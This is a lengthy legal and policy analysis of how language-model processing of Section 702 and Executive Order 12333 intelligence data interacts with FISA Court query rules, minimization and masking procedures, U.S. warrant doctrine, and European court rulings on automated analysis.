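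Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one anonymous account in 10,000 had a true match, their system could find 9% of the matches while keeping 90% of its answers right, by answering only in the clearest cases. This seems to contradict the base-rate problem, but they tested the system on only about 5,000 accounts with no match. At those rates, a single false match among the 5,000 would have cut the share of right answers to about 4%, so the estimate depends on the system having made none at its strictest setting. A sample that small cannot show whether the system would make one mistake in 10,000 accounts or one in a million.

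### Why threat predictions are hard to check

Researchers can test re-identification because they know the right answer, but predictions of violence rarely have a right answer to check against. Just Security points out that if a model flags someone who never attacks anybody, the flag may have been false, or something may have stopped the attack. If someone the model did not flag later carries out an attack, the model may have missed the signs, or there may have been none.

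An agency could still estimate the rate of false alarms by running the model on data from 100,000 randomly chosen people and assuming that nearly everyone flagged was harmless. The share of threats that the model catches is much harder to measure, because that requires data from a large group of people known to have been planning attacks. There have been few attackers, and future ones may write differently. A vendor's claim that its model catches 99% of threats would therefore be nearly impossible to test.

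Examining the model doesn't solve this, because companies usually treat their training data as a trade secret and nobody yet has a reliable way to confirm from a model's internals that it is reasoning correctly.

### What source citations can repair

Intelligence agencies have long had rules, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), meant to stop analysts from presenting guesses as facts. According to the Belfer Center (2024), a research center at Harvard, the law behind these rules drew on the official inquiries into the September 11 attacks and into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction.

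ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) tells analysts to separate information from their own judgments, explain what they are unsure of and consider other explanations. It also assigns probability ranges to phrases such as "very likely", which means 80% to 95%. On the same scale, an analyst reporting honestly on someone flagged by the imaginary detector would write that there was "almost no chance" the person was a threat.

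ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* requires numbered notes that let a reader find each source. A language model that answers from its training can't meet this requirement, because its answer doesn't come from any particular document. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and the model then writes an answer that cites them. Analysts must also keep a record of sources that may change or disappear, and the rule gives a chat transcript as one example. Saving a model's answers would preserve what the analyst saw, but the model might answer the same question differently next time.

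*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers traits such as age, income and occupation from a person's posts and cites the posts it relied on. In a test on 208 real Reddit users, it got age and sex right about 85% of the time. It could trace more than 98% of its answers to specific posts. These were usually about 3% of the user's history, so a person could check an answer without reading thousands of comments.

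Two people judged whether the posts supported the answers, and they said yes in 85% of cases. They also said yes to 33% of the sets that Khan and colleagues had picked at random from the same user's posts. People who know the conclusion can evidently find support for it in unrelated material, so an analyst's approval of a citation is weak evidence that the model was right.

The cited posts were clearly relevant, but they were also often insufficient to support the answer. A model given only those posts inferred the right trait 52% of the time on the Reddit data, compared with 7.5% when given random posts.

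A citation lets a reader check that a message exists and that the model reported it accurately. The reader can also reject a bad inference, such as when a model cites a message about programming as evidence that the writer is a man. But citations don't reveal evidence the model left out, such as a later message showing that a threat was a joke. To find that, the reader would have to search the rest of the person's messages, which is the work the model was used to avoid.

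In January 2025, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extended the older rules to AI tools. Agencies must design the tools, "when relevant", so that staff can follow the standards on analysis and sourcing. Agencies must also keep data traceable "to the maximum extent practicable". Staff remain responsible for conclusions they reach with AI.

However, the sourcing requirements apply only to certain reports that an agency distributes outside its own organization. A model's suggestion that an analyst look more closely at someone is not such a report, even if it leads to a search of that person's messages, so a false lead could start an investigation without meeting those requirements. The analytic standards also exempt purely law enforcement information, which could exclude some of the FBI's work.

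## Whether machine analysis counts as a search

Once the government has collected an American's messages under Section 702, most of the remaining legal protection depends on the query, the step in which someone uses search terms to retrieve raw data. According to CERL, a research center on law and ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, the query rules rest on the assumption that nobody knows what a stored message contains, or who sent or received it, until a query retrieves it.

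That assumption fails if a language model reads every message on arrival, works out who wrote it and files the result before anyone types a search term. The query rules protect people from this reading only if it counts as a query, and the Fourth Amendment protects them only if it counts as a search.

### What the NSA's software may do before a query

In 2023 the NSA rewrote its Section 702 procedures to separate "processing" from querying. Processing includes any step necessary to turn raw data "into an intelligible form" and "any machine-initiated action designed to identify, curate, label, or organize such information". ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications* gives labeling and indexing as examples and explains that analysts often cannot run a query until software has done this work.

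Under the definition, software does more than process information if it "presents information for human inspection" or if, without a person looking, it "produces and makes affirmative use of information" for an investigation, intelligence analysis or prevention.

As a result, the NSA can process data without following the rules for queries, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the *Texas Law Review*, points out that this exemption appears only in the NSA's procedures, not in Section 702 itself, and could let some analysis take place outside the statute's limits.

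The FISA Court approved the change in April 2023 anyway. It treated entering a term, running it against the database and retrieving results as a single action, with retrieval the essential part, so software that only sorts the data does not perform a query. The court also considered why Congress had regulated queries, and concluded that Americans lose privacy only when someone inspects their information or the government uses it, even if the data is already searchable.

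The court weighed the intrusion from processing against the government's interest in foreign intelligence to decide whether processing was reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. It found processing much less intrusive than human review and thought it could even increase privacy. For example, one classified NSA system automatically creates smaller datasets from a larger pool. Analysts must still query these datasets to see their contents, and the court found that they were less likely to contain Americans' information.

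Suppose the NSA ran the Ohio freight broker's emails to Dubai through a language model. The model could translate them, tag them as complaints about a late container, list her employer and her son's college, guess her politics and score the likelihood that she is helping to ship missile parts. Each of these steps identifies, labels or organizes information, so under the wording of the definition, all of them could count as processing as long as the results stay inside the system.

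The court's reasons fit this example badly. It considered processing unintrusive because processing does not involve reviewing the information itself. That fairly describes an index, which only records that the word "container" occurs in a particular message, but a model has to review what the broker wrote in order to score her.

### The CIA tool

In April 2024 the FISA Court applied the same reasoning to the CIA. The agency had developed a tool "to help CIA personnel review large volumes of information efficiently", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certification 2024-A and Its Predecessor Certifications*. The tool mines and processes Section 702 data as it arrives. To use it, analysts must switch it on when they submit a query, and it then returns only information related to their search terms. The court held that the tool's own operation was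 not a query. The public learned of the ruling seven months later, when ODNI (2024) released a redacted copy of the opinion.

The CIA's querying procedures dated from 2019 and, unlike the NSA's, had no exemption for processing. The court still approved the tool because the tool's work would have counted as processing under the NSA's procedures. The court now distinguishes processing from querying when it interprets the word "query", so an agency can benefit from the exemption without writing it into its own rules.

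The government blacked out the details of how the tool works. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* suggests that it resembles a search engine that uses a language model to index documents by meaning. This is an informed guess, based on the order of the tool's steps and on public information about older NSA search systems.

### Why a person has to start each query

The FISA Court accepted that software can harm someone even if no official reads that person's messages. Its example was an algorithm that analyzes private communications and adds an American to the no-fly list. Because the algorithm has made affirmative use of the information, the rules for queries apply to it under the court's reading.

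Those rules require a factual reason before the search. When a model is used to look for suspects, that reason normally comes from reading the messages, but the model may not retrieve or use the messages until there is a reason. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* concludes that the court has in effect required a human analyst to start and justify each query. It says this requirement arises because the statute demands reasons in advance, and notes that the court didn't claim human analysts had better judgment.

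The court did not announce a general ban on automated queries, so this is an inference from its ruling. The protection may also be weaker than it sounds. Whether a model can supply a reason in advance depends on what other material it has processed. It could use a newspaper article about smuggled missile parts, or messages collected under Executive Order 12333, to draft a factual reason for searching the broker's address without opening the Section 702 database. According to the note, a system able to do this might comply. An analyst who then approved a hundred such drafts in an afternoon would formally have started every search, even though the model had selected them.

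The court's reading is a more serious obstacle to unrequested alerts. If a model scans incoming messages and sends an analyst the broker's name, it has presented information for human inspection, and nobody has recorded a reason for looking at her. An agency might reply that an analyst had justified a standing instruction to flag messages about missile parts. Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 ruling settles how long or how broad such an instruction could be.

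### The human observability argument

Many legal scholars think a computer cannot invade anyone's privacy by itself. One of them, Matthew Tokson, argued that the harm comes from exposure to an observer "capable of judging us and imposing social sanctions". On this view, a machine can process a love letter without embarrassing its author.

The no-fly example is a problem for that view because the passenger suffers even though nobody has read anything. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* therefore proposes a broader test, human observability. Under this test, information is harmless while it stays inside an automated system, however the system processes it. It leaves when a person sees it or when the system does something people can observe, such as putting a name on a list. A court should then examine the action more closely, but observability alone does not make the action illegal.

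Orin Kerr, who proposed the equilibrium-adjustment theory, has reached a similar position on digital searches. He reads Supreme Court decisions as tying a search to human observation, and he would judge the whole chain from query to output by what it reveals to people. But he leaves AI-based queries out of his analysis because nobody can see how the model arrives at its output. The note answers that a court that controls what goes into the system and what comes out doesn't need to understand how the system works internally.

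The argument that machine analysis is not a search has practical appeal. If every automated reading of a message were a search, the government might need legal justification to scan its own stored data for viruses or index it. Automated sorting can also reduce the number of private messages that officials read.

*Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), a Supreme Court decision about drug-sniffing dogs, offers some further support. The Court held that a dog's sniff of a car during a lawful traffic stop was not a search, because it could reveal only illegal drugs. The note likens this to the FISA Court's view that the rules restrict analysts to looking for foreign intelligence. There would be a good argument for treating a model the same way if it could reveal only real missile deals. But a language model can answer almost any question about the people in a database, and most of the people flagged by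 even a very accurate model are innocent when it is looking for something rare.

Kerr's caution about AI also points to a problem that the note does not resolve, which is that a court looking only at a model's output could mistake a large disclosure for a small one. A keyword search shows the analyst particular messages, so a judge can see what the government learned. A model might show only a score of 0.93 next to someone's name. That score may summarize years of correspondence, and it's hard to tell which private facts went into it.

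### Testing the argument on a ranked list

Suppose an NSA model reads all 250 million communications that the agency was acquiring a year as of 2011. It scores everyone who appears in them on how likely they are to be involved in weapons smuggling, and an analyst sees only the hundred highest-scoring names.

The rules for queries should apply when the analyst sees the list, because showing it to the analyst is not processing. Whether the model's earlier reading of the messages was also part of the query depends on when it happened. If the analyst typed a question and the model then read the messages to answer it, the reading was probably part of the query, because the FISA Court treats everything from search term to result as one action. If the model had scored everyone in advance, the reading was processing, and the query began only when the analyst asked for the list. An agency could therefore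 move most of the analysis outside the query rules by doing it earlier, although the people in the database would be no better off.

The query rules also measure a search's breadth mainly by its results, so a list of a hundred names may seem narrow even though the software read everything to produce it. The additional checks on searches for Americans apply when the search term identifies a U.S. person. A request for the most likely smugglers doesn't identify anyone, so it could avoid those checks even if half of the people on the resulting list were Americans.

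The observability test gives the hundred people on the list some protection, because information about them has left the system. The analyst needed a reason to expect the search to return foreign intelligence, but not a reason to suspect any particular person on the list.

Everyone below the hundredth name gets no protection under the test, because no person has learned anything about them. That seems reasonable for someone in 200,000th place but is harder to accept for the person in 101st. The model has already analyzed that person's messages and produced a suspicion score, and their name and score will stay private only as long as the analyst doesn't ask for a longer list.

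### Hasbajrami and the dispute over warrants

Federal judges disagree about whether an agency needs a warrant to search Section 702 data for information about an American. The leading case, *United States v. Hasbajrami*, began in September 2011, when agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident, as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement for Certain FISA 702* (2026), he pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received a 15-year sentence before the government revealed that some of its evidence came from earlier Section 702 surveillance. He withdrew his plea, failed to have the evidence excluded, and pleaded guilty again while keeping his right to appeal.

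In 2019 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, upheld the collection of his emails but treated searches of the stored emails as "a separate Fourth Amendment event" that had to be reasonable in its own right. The judges compared this to the rule that police who lawfully seize a phone still need a warrant to look through it. They also wrote that if domestic law enforcement could search a huge store of messages on request, the program would begin "to look more like a dragnet". The record contained too little about the searches for the judges to decide whether they had been lawful, so the court sent the case back.

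That led to the district court's February 2025 ruling that searching for Hasbajrami had presumptively required a warrant. The government relied on a foreign intelligence exception, which applies if getting a warrant would hinder a purpose beyond ordinary law enforcement. The judge accepted that the searches had such a purpose, but they had taken place over many months and the government had not explained how getting a warrant would have hindered it. The judge still declined to suppress the evidence, under the good-faith exception, and a second appeal was pending in late March 2026.

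The FISA Court takes the opposite view. It held in 2024 that a search for an American is not a separate constitutional event, and it judged the program as a whole. The court found that the rules on targeting, minimization and queries together make the searches reasonable without a warrant.

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* prefers the FISA Court's approach. It argues that a phone can contain nearly every detail of its owner's life, while Section 702 data contains only what an American exchanged with foreign targets. The point about quantity is sound for someone like the freight broker, but less convincing now that a model can infer a person's income, occupation or politics from messages about other subjects.

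If the Second Circuit upholds the 2025 ruling, analysts would still not need a warrant under the FISA Court's rulings, but district courts within the Second Circuit could exclude what they found, according to the Congressional Research Service. Exclusion would matter to prosecutors, but much less to an intelligence agency that never intended to go to trial.

Neither view deals directly with a model that reads the whole database. Hasbajrami's case concerned search terms connected to one man, so the courts did not have to consider such a model. A warrant rule limited to such terms would protect the broker from an analyst who typed her name, but not from a model that found her without it. Parts of the reasoning could apply more broadly, especially the principle that lawful collection does not authorize every later search. Under that principle, a judge might decide that scoring every American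 in the database is a search even if no one sees the scores.

### What is public about AI and Section 702 data

The Center Square, a news service, reported in 2026 that the intelligence agencies and the Justice Department had denied using AI in FISA databases and had not answered lawmakers' requests for proof. The article does not date the denial or quote it, so it is unclear whether officials used "AI" to mean only language models or also older software that sorts and ranks data.

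*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* concludes instead that the agencies have probably been using AI-based tools in Section 702 surveillance for several years. Court rulings show that the NSA and the CIA had permission to run automated processing on raw communications, but the public versions omit the technology, so they do not settle whether the agencies used AI. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has sued for records on how the NSA uses AI. According to Common Dreams, the agencies had released none when the ACLU filed its complaint.

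The legal permission doesn't depend on the answer. The NSA's definition depends on what the software does and where the results go, so it could cover either a keyword index or a language model. The NSA's querying procedures carried over unchanged in March 2025, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025).

### European courts treat the analysis itself as an intrusion

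European judges ask whether the state has interfered with someone's private life or personal data, and then whether the interference was lawful, necessary and proportionate. They can therefore find an interference and still allow the activity. In American law, calling something a search often means the government needs a warrant or an exception, which gives judges a reason to define searches narrowly. This helps explain why European courts have been more willing to apply privacy rights to analysis by software.

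**The Strasbourg court.** The European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against the 46 countries of the Council of Europe, considered British mass surveillance in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. United Kingdom* (2021). It divided bulk interception into four stages:

1. The agency intercepts communications and stores them for a time.
2. Software applies search terms or more complex queries to them.
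3. Analysts examine the selected material.
4. The agency keeps the results, uses them and may share them.

The court held that the right to private life applies at every stage and that the interference grows from one stage to the next. Software that searches messages before an analyst sees them therefore needs safeguards. The need is greatest when the agency analyzes information about a particular person or an analyst examines the content of messages. A model that compiles a profile of the freight broker is analyzing information about a particular person, so there is a good argument that the strictest safeguards should apply even before an official opens the profile.

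The judges allowed bulk interception if it had independent approval at the start, supervision during the operation and independent review afterwards. Britain's system did not meet these requirements because a government minister approved the warrants, the applications did not describe the categories of search terms, and terms linked to identifiable people did not need prior internal approval.

In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023), the court extended this protection to people outside Britain. The government argued that it owed no duty to two men who lived abroad, but the court held that the interference happened in Britain, where the agency intercepted, searched and examined the messages. Section 702's special rules for queries, by contrast, protect mainly U.S. persons.

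In 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a law that makes airlines give passenger records to the police. Software compares each passenger with watchlists and with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. The law requires officials to set these criteria in advance. The court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight of each one, without human intervention or review. It was also concerned that no one might be able to explain why an opaque system had picked out a passenger, which would make it hard for the passenger to challenge the result in court.

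The court had evidence that when officials checked the people the existing software had flagged in 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six were false matches. It required that a person review every match.

It is unclear whether the ruling would exclude language models. Many do not change after training, so they do not rewrite their own criteria in use. But nobody wrote down those criteria in advance. Their outputs are also at least as hard to explain as those of the systems the court had in mind, so the concern about opacity applies even if the models do not count as "self-learning".

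Two later judgments are relevant to how much a human reviewer adds. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU court held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same logic, an analyst who nearly always accepts a model's ranking has not really made the decision, although the case concerned ordinary data protection law, which does not govern intelligence work. In a 2024 case about a French anti-piracy agency that linked internet addresses to people's names, the court held that any required prior review by a court or an independent body could not be entirely automated.

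The EU court has limited authority over intelligence agencies because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. EU law applies when a government makes airlines or phone companies process or hand over data, but generally not when an intelligence service collects and analyzes messages with its own equipment.

Germany's Constitutional Court has rejected the idea behind human observability most directly. In Bavaria, police cameras read the license plates of passing cars, and a computer compared them with a list of wanted vehicles. If a plate didn't match, the system deleted it immediately, before any officer saw it. In 2008, the court held that this did not interfere with the rights of drivers whose plates didn't match. It reversed itself in December 2018, holding that the check interfered with the rights of every driver whose plate was compared, whether or not it matched.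 The person in 101st place on the ranked list is in much the same position as a driver whose plate didn't match.

In February 2023 the court applied similar thinking to data that the police already held. Hesse's police were using Palantir software to connect records from separate databases, and Hamburg had a law allowing similar analysis. The court found that automated analysis interferes with informational self-determination, a person's right to control the use of their data. It treated this interference as separate from the original collection because combining records can produce new knowledge about people.

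How strict the rules must be depends on the amount and type of data and on what the software does with it. A simple comparison of records is less intrusive than an open-ended search for patterns. The court gave particular attention to self-learning systems, which may develop patterns that officers cannot trace. Police may use the most intrusive methods only to protect especially important interests, such as life and liberty, against a danger they can describe in specific terms. Lawmakers can allow analysis on weaker grounds if they also restrict the data and methods. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to rewrite its own.

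The dispute continued in July 2025, when the Society for Civil Rights, a German legal group, filed a constitutional complaint against the Bavarian police's use of Palantir software.

### What each approach would forbid

None of these cases involved a language model that reads stored intelligence data. The table applies the courts' reasoning to three ways of using such a model.

| Approach | The model scores every message, and nobody sees the scores | An analyst asks for a ranked list of people | The model puts someone on a watchlist by itself |
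|---|---|---|---|
| FISA Court | Allowed as processing | Allowed for a foreign intelligence purpose, with a recorded reason | Forbidden unless a valid reason came before the search |
| District court in *Hasbajrami* | Not addressed | Warrant presumptively needed if the request identifies an American; otherwise not addressed | Not addressed |
| Strasbourg court | Forbidden without independent approval and supervision | Forbidden without stronger safeguards for the people it singles out | Probably forbidden without the strictest safeguards |
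| EU court, passenger records | Forbidden if the system changes its criteria without human review | Forbidden unless a person checks each match | Forbidden if the automated result is the only basis |
| German Constitutional Court, police data | Forbidden without a specific danger or tight legal limits on data and methods | The same, with stricter limits for opaque or self-learning systems | Probably forbidden on the model's result alone |

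The FISA Court and the European courts disagree most about scores that no one sees. The FISA Court allows an agency to produce them without a reason for scoring any particular person, while the European courts require a justification before the analysis begins. But the FISA Court's yearly review brings Section 702 closer to the Strasbourg standard. Under Executive Order 12333, by contrast, an agency could use a model to read messages without any judge having approved the procedures.

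## How minimization rules work when a model reads the data

Congress let agencies keep the messages that Americans exchange with foreign targets, provided they limit what happens to those messages. Minimization procedures specify how long an agency may hold information about a U.S. person, when a report may name that person, and who else may receive the information. Separate querying procedures cover searches. Analysts apply most of these rules as they read. Each time NSA analysts review a message, they must decide whether it is foreign or domestic, whether a target sent or received it, and whether it seems to contain foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

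In a 2026 analysis for Just Security, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that favors tighter surveillance laws, makes the fullest public argument that language models weaken these rules. ODNI made the NSA's procedures public in May 2025, but the effect of models on them is a prediction. No agency has said publicly that it uses a language model to decide which messages to keep or to identify masked Americans, and any FISA Court ruling on the subject is still classified.

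The Ohio freight broker can serve as a test case if we assume that she is innocent. The shipping agent in Dubai used her company to move missile parts without her knowledge. The NSA has a year of her emails to him and refers to her in its reports as "USP1".

### Deleting her emails

Under the NSA's *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024), staff must destroy information about an American as soon as they can identify it as clearly irrelevant, for example because it contains no foreign intelligence. If nobody makes that judgment, the NSA can normally keep the information for five years after the certification authorizing its collection expires. A certification lasts up to a year, so the NSA can keep a message for almost six years. Emails collected under the current approval, which ends on March 17, 2027, could stay until March 2032 if the same limit still applies.

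The NSA can keep these communications longer in two main ways. The head of its Operations Directorate can extend the period for a whole category of communications, in writing and for a stated time, and the FISA Court is notified of each extension. The NSA can also keep an individual message if the rules would allow it to name the American in a report. The procedures do not specify which official must decide whether to keep an individual message.

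With human analysts, the broker's privacy depends largely on her emails going unread. Most are about late containers, and nobody has time to open them. The analysts therefore don't know that the emails are irrelevant and don't delete them early, but nobody argues for keeping them either, so they are deleted in 2032.

A model could read every message on the day it arrives and draft a reason to keep it. Just Security expects officials to receive so many of these drafts that their approval stops working as a check. Analysts might also mark more messages as potentially useful, in case a model later finds a connection they missed. The five-year limit would still exist, but much less data would be deleted under it.

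The court could at least see a large number of category extensions, but an outsider would find it much harder to see decisions on individual messages.

One ground for keeping a message is that it indicates an American "may be the target of intelligence activities of a foreign power", and a model could write that about almost any shipper who deals with the Dubai agent. Someone who approves one of these drafts every minute, all day, is not considering whether each message meets the standard.

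The legal test for Americans is also stricter than relevance. Under FISA, information about a foreigner only has to relate to a foreign intelligence need, while information about a U.S. person has to be necessary to it. According to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the FISA Court refused a new certification on drug trafficking in February 2025 because the NSA and CIA had not written the necessity test into their minimization and querying rules. It approved the certification in April, after the agencies added the test. Search by meaning scores how closely a message relates to a question, but it doesn't measure whether the agency needs the message. A draft that explains only why the broker's email is relevant should therefore fail the test, but the person checking it has to notice that the explanation of necessity is missing.

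Another exception covers messages that appear "to contain secret meaning". The NSA may keep these while it is trying to decipher them and for five years after it succeeds. A model that checks every message for codes could often flag ones that an analyst would rarely suspect, such as a complaint about customs.

The same technology could make the rule stricter. If a model labels an email "late container, no intelligence value" on arrival, the NSA has arguably identified it as irrelevant and should delete it years earlier than it otherwise would. The agency could answer that the procedures leave this judgment to "personnel", and that no person has read the label. The FBI's *Section 702 Minimization Procedures* (2024) raise a similar problem. They set one time limit for information that has not been reviewed and another for reviewed information that does not meet the standard for keeping it,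 so the limit could depend on whether a model's reading counts as a "review". If agencies can use a model's reading to justify keeping a message, a fair rule would also require them to delete messages on the same basis.

Deletion also has to cover what a model has made from the emails. When the Justice Department doubts that the NSA had a proper basis for choosing a target, the NSA has 90 days to find and restrict everything it acquired as a result. If the choice proves improper, the agency has another 30 days to destroy the material and recall reports that used it. Software can find the original messages by their identifiers. A profile of the broker that draws on hundreds of messages is harder to correct, and removing her emails from a model trained on them might require retraining it. The procedures do not restrict activities necessary to "create, test, or conduct technical maintenance"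 of the NSA's systems. It is not public whether the agency thinks this exception covers training a language model.

### Finding her without her name

The strictest search rules apply when an analyst types in the broker's email address. Under the NSA's *Querying Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024), a lawyer in the general counsel's office must approve the search term before the analyst can use it to search the content of messages. The analyst must give facts showing that the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. Approval lasts at most a year, and the NSA keeps a record of the term, the user, the facts and the approving lawyer for at least five years. Searches of metadata, such as who emailed whom, require supporting facts but not a lawyer's approval.

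Just Security describes the trigger for these safeguards as a typed identifier, such as a name or email address. The NSA's definition is broader and covers any term "reasonably likely to identify one or more specific United States persons", including details that identify someone only in combination. A search for a "Ford Crown Victoria" does not qualify, but one that adds a license plate number does. By the same reasoning, a question about "the Dubai agent's freight broker in Ohio" probably qualifies, even if the analyst doesn't know her name.

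An analyst doesn't need a lawyer's approval to ask a model about a topic. If the analyst asks who is arranging freight for the missile network, the model can identify the American broker and summarize her emails. Keyword searches have always turned up Americans whom nobody was looking for, but a search for "container" might return thousands of messages, and the analyst would have to read the broker's to learn anything about her. With a model, the analyst can learn about her without reading them.

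Restore the Fourth, a group that campaigns against mass surveillance, predicts in *Why Bother "Querying" FISA Databases When You Can "Prompt" Instead?* (2026) that officials will be able to choose between a query, which they must log and justify, and a prompt, which they need not. That overstates the gap in the NSA's rules. A prompt that retrieves raw messages fits the definition of a query, and ODNI confirms that every Section 702 query must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, whether or not it concerns an American. If the prompt contains no term that identifies a U.S. person, the analyst does avoid the lawyer's approval and the record of supporting facts, which are required only for such terms.

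A model that runs its own follow-up searches complicates this, because its first search might reveal the broker's address and its second might use it. The second search needs approval, and software could be built to pause it until someone approves. But the model could avoid needing approval by searching the Dubai agent's account for more messages about freight, which would return most of the same emails.

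One remedy is to apply the safeguards to the results as well as the query. The system could withhold an American's messages from the results until the analyst recorded a reason to see them. To do that, the system would need to know who is American. The NSA presumes that someone whose location is unknown is not a U.S. person unless there is evidence otherwise. A model could find such evidence where no analyst would look, but it would also miss some.

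Restore the Fourth wants Congress to count a query each time a model ingests an American's communications, for both reporting and warrant requirements. This would protect the broker before anyone asked a question. It would also reverse the FISA Court's view that processing is not a query. The government could hardly get a warrant for every American in the database before software sorted it, so the proposal would come close to banning the use of language models on Section 702 data.

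### Working out who "USP1" is

Suppose the NSA reports that the network moves missile parts through ordinary freight companies. Readers need to understand the method, but they don't need the broker's name. The NSA may send the report if it replaces her identity with a general term, so that the information "cannot reasonably be connected with an identifiable United States person". The report calls her "USP1, a freight broker in Ohio".

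An official who wants the name has to ask the agency that wrote the report. The agency considers whether the official needs it and records the decision. Such requests rose sharply in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). A determined official could always have tried to identify USP1 from trade directories, but asking was easier.

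With a model, the official may find it easier to guess a masked identity than to request it. The official could give the model a series of reports on the network, along with public shipping records, and ask who fits the description. According to Just Security, this involves no unmasking request and leaves no obvious paper trail. The experiments on masked interviews suggest that it could work. A single intelligence report may contain fewer personal details than an interview, but a series of reports about the same person would reveal more.

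The model's guess about who USP1 is could also be wrong. When an official formally requests the identity, the answer comes from the NSA, which knows who USP1 is. A model might pick another broker in Ohio, and the NSA couldn't correct the mistake because nobody had asked it. That broker would come under suspicion, while USP1 would remain anonymous.

As worded, the masking rule may already require more than replacing a name with a label. Whether information can "reasonably be connected" with someone depends on the tools its readers have, so a description that was safe ten years ago may not be safe now. The NSA could test each draft by asking a model to identify USP1, and remove details until the model failed. "A freight broker in Ohio" might become "an employee of a U.S. company", which protects her better but gives the reader less information about how the network operates. Agencies that receive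 reports could also log any model output that names a masked American and treat it as an unmasking request.

### When an inference travels further than the email

The NSA may name the broker only to recipients who need her identity for their official duties, and only on listed grounds, such as signs that she may be an agent of a foreign power. Agencies that receive her raw messages apply their own procedures. According to ODNI's booklet *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2026), the FBI and the Justice Department also cannot use an American's incidentally collected communications to prosecute that person unless the case involves national security or one of a few other very serious crimes.

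A human analyst might send the FBI a report that quotes one of the broker's emails. The agent who reads the report can see how weak the evidence is, because the email is a complaint about a late container, with no mention of missiles.

A model might instead produce the line "procurement network, likelihood 0.93". The sharing rule still applies, since it covers any dissemination "based on" information about a U.S. person, but someone can copy the score into another database without the email or the markings that show where it came from. An officer who later sees the score beside the broker's name can't tell how weak the evidence was, or that Section 702 restrictions apply.

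Just Security warns that an inference of this kind could influence which databases officials search and could end up in an FBI investigation or an immigration case. The limit on prosecutions would help little in an immigration case, which is not a criminal proceeding. This matters most for permanent residents, whom the government can try to deport.

A model's inferences are also harder to recall. If the NSA withdraws a report, it must tell the recipients not to use or share it further, but it can't do this for a score that someone has copied into a watchlist without noting the source. For the sharing rules to keep working, each inference would need a record of the messages behind it, the legal authority for collecting them and their deletion date. Deleting the messages would then delete the inference, or at least force someone to reconsider it.

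### The same emails under Executive Order 12333

The NSA might also have obtained the broker's emails by copying traffic from a foreign data center. Executive Order 12333 would then govern them, and because the order allows bulk collection, the agency could hold her messages to people who were never targets. Just Security reports that the CIA has run bulk programs that collected Americans' financial records. An analyst could learn much more about her from a model with access to those messages and her financial records than from one that had only her emails to Dubai.

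The minimization rules are similar in outline but generally weaker:

| | Section 702 | Executive Order 12333 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping data | Usually five years after the certification expires; the FISA Court hears about extensions by category | Usually five years; a senior official can extend it, with no court involved |
| FBI searches for an American | Written facts and prior approval, with few exceptions | No specific search rules; a "valid purpose" and compliance with the law |
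| Names in reports | Masked unless an exception applies | Broadly the same |
| Who approves the rules | The Attorney General adopts them and the FISA Court reviews them | The executive branch alone; they vary by agency |
| Public information | Yearly statistics and some court opinions | Mostly leaks and occasional answers to senators |

The difference is greatest for searches. An FBI agent who asks a model about the broker by name under the executive order faces few legal conditions, so the main obstacle used to be the work of reading the results. The model removes most of that work. If a model in the 12333 database exceeded its retention limit, no judge would be able to find out.

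### What software does better than people

Human analysts have not applied minimization rules reliably. POGO's *Declassified Report Reveals NSA Broke Surveillance Rules* describes a September 2021 watchdog report which found that, years after the Snowden leaks, the NSA was still breaking rules on searches for Americans' communications. A model should be compared with real analysts, who forget, mistype and get tired.

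Software is well suited to the mechanical parts of minimization, such as deleting a message on the day its retention period ends, refusing access to anyone without the right training, and masking names. The NSA's querying procedures give the example of a script that replaces a known American's name throughout a spreadsheet with "U.S. Person 1", and they exempt this work from the query rules. Such a script finds only the names it is given, but a language model could also catch a nickname or a phrase that refers to the person, such as "my broker in Dayton".

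Automated translation might reduce sharing with foreign governments. The NSA may send them raw messages for help with language or technical content, as long as they use the material only for that purpose and keep no permanent record. If a model could translate the broker's correspondence inside the NSA, no foreign official would need to see it. The FISA Court's remark that processing may increase privacy is plausible in cases like this, where software replaces a human reader, but less plausible where software reads messages that no human would have opened.

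Models could also help estimate how many Americans' communications Section 702 collects, a question the agencies have avoided for years. ODNI says the agencies have been unable to devise an accurate estimate and want to do so without unduly violating Americans' privacy. That concern is harder to sustain if, as the government has persuaded the FISA Court, machine processing barely intrudes on privacy. A model could label a random sample of the communications, and analysts could check some of the labels to measure its error rate. This check would be necessary because models can badly misjudge nationality from someone's writing.

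The main argument against relying on automation is that a software flaw affects everyone with the characteristic that triggers it, while a careless analyst exposes a few people. If 25 million messages a year involved Americans, to take a hypothetical figure, a model that failed to recognize 1% of them would leave 250,000 unprotected.

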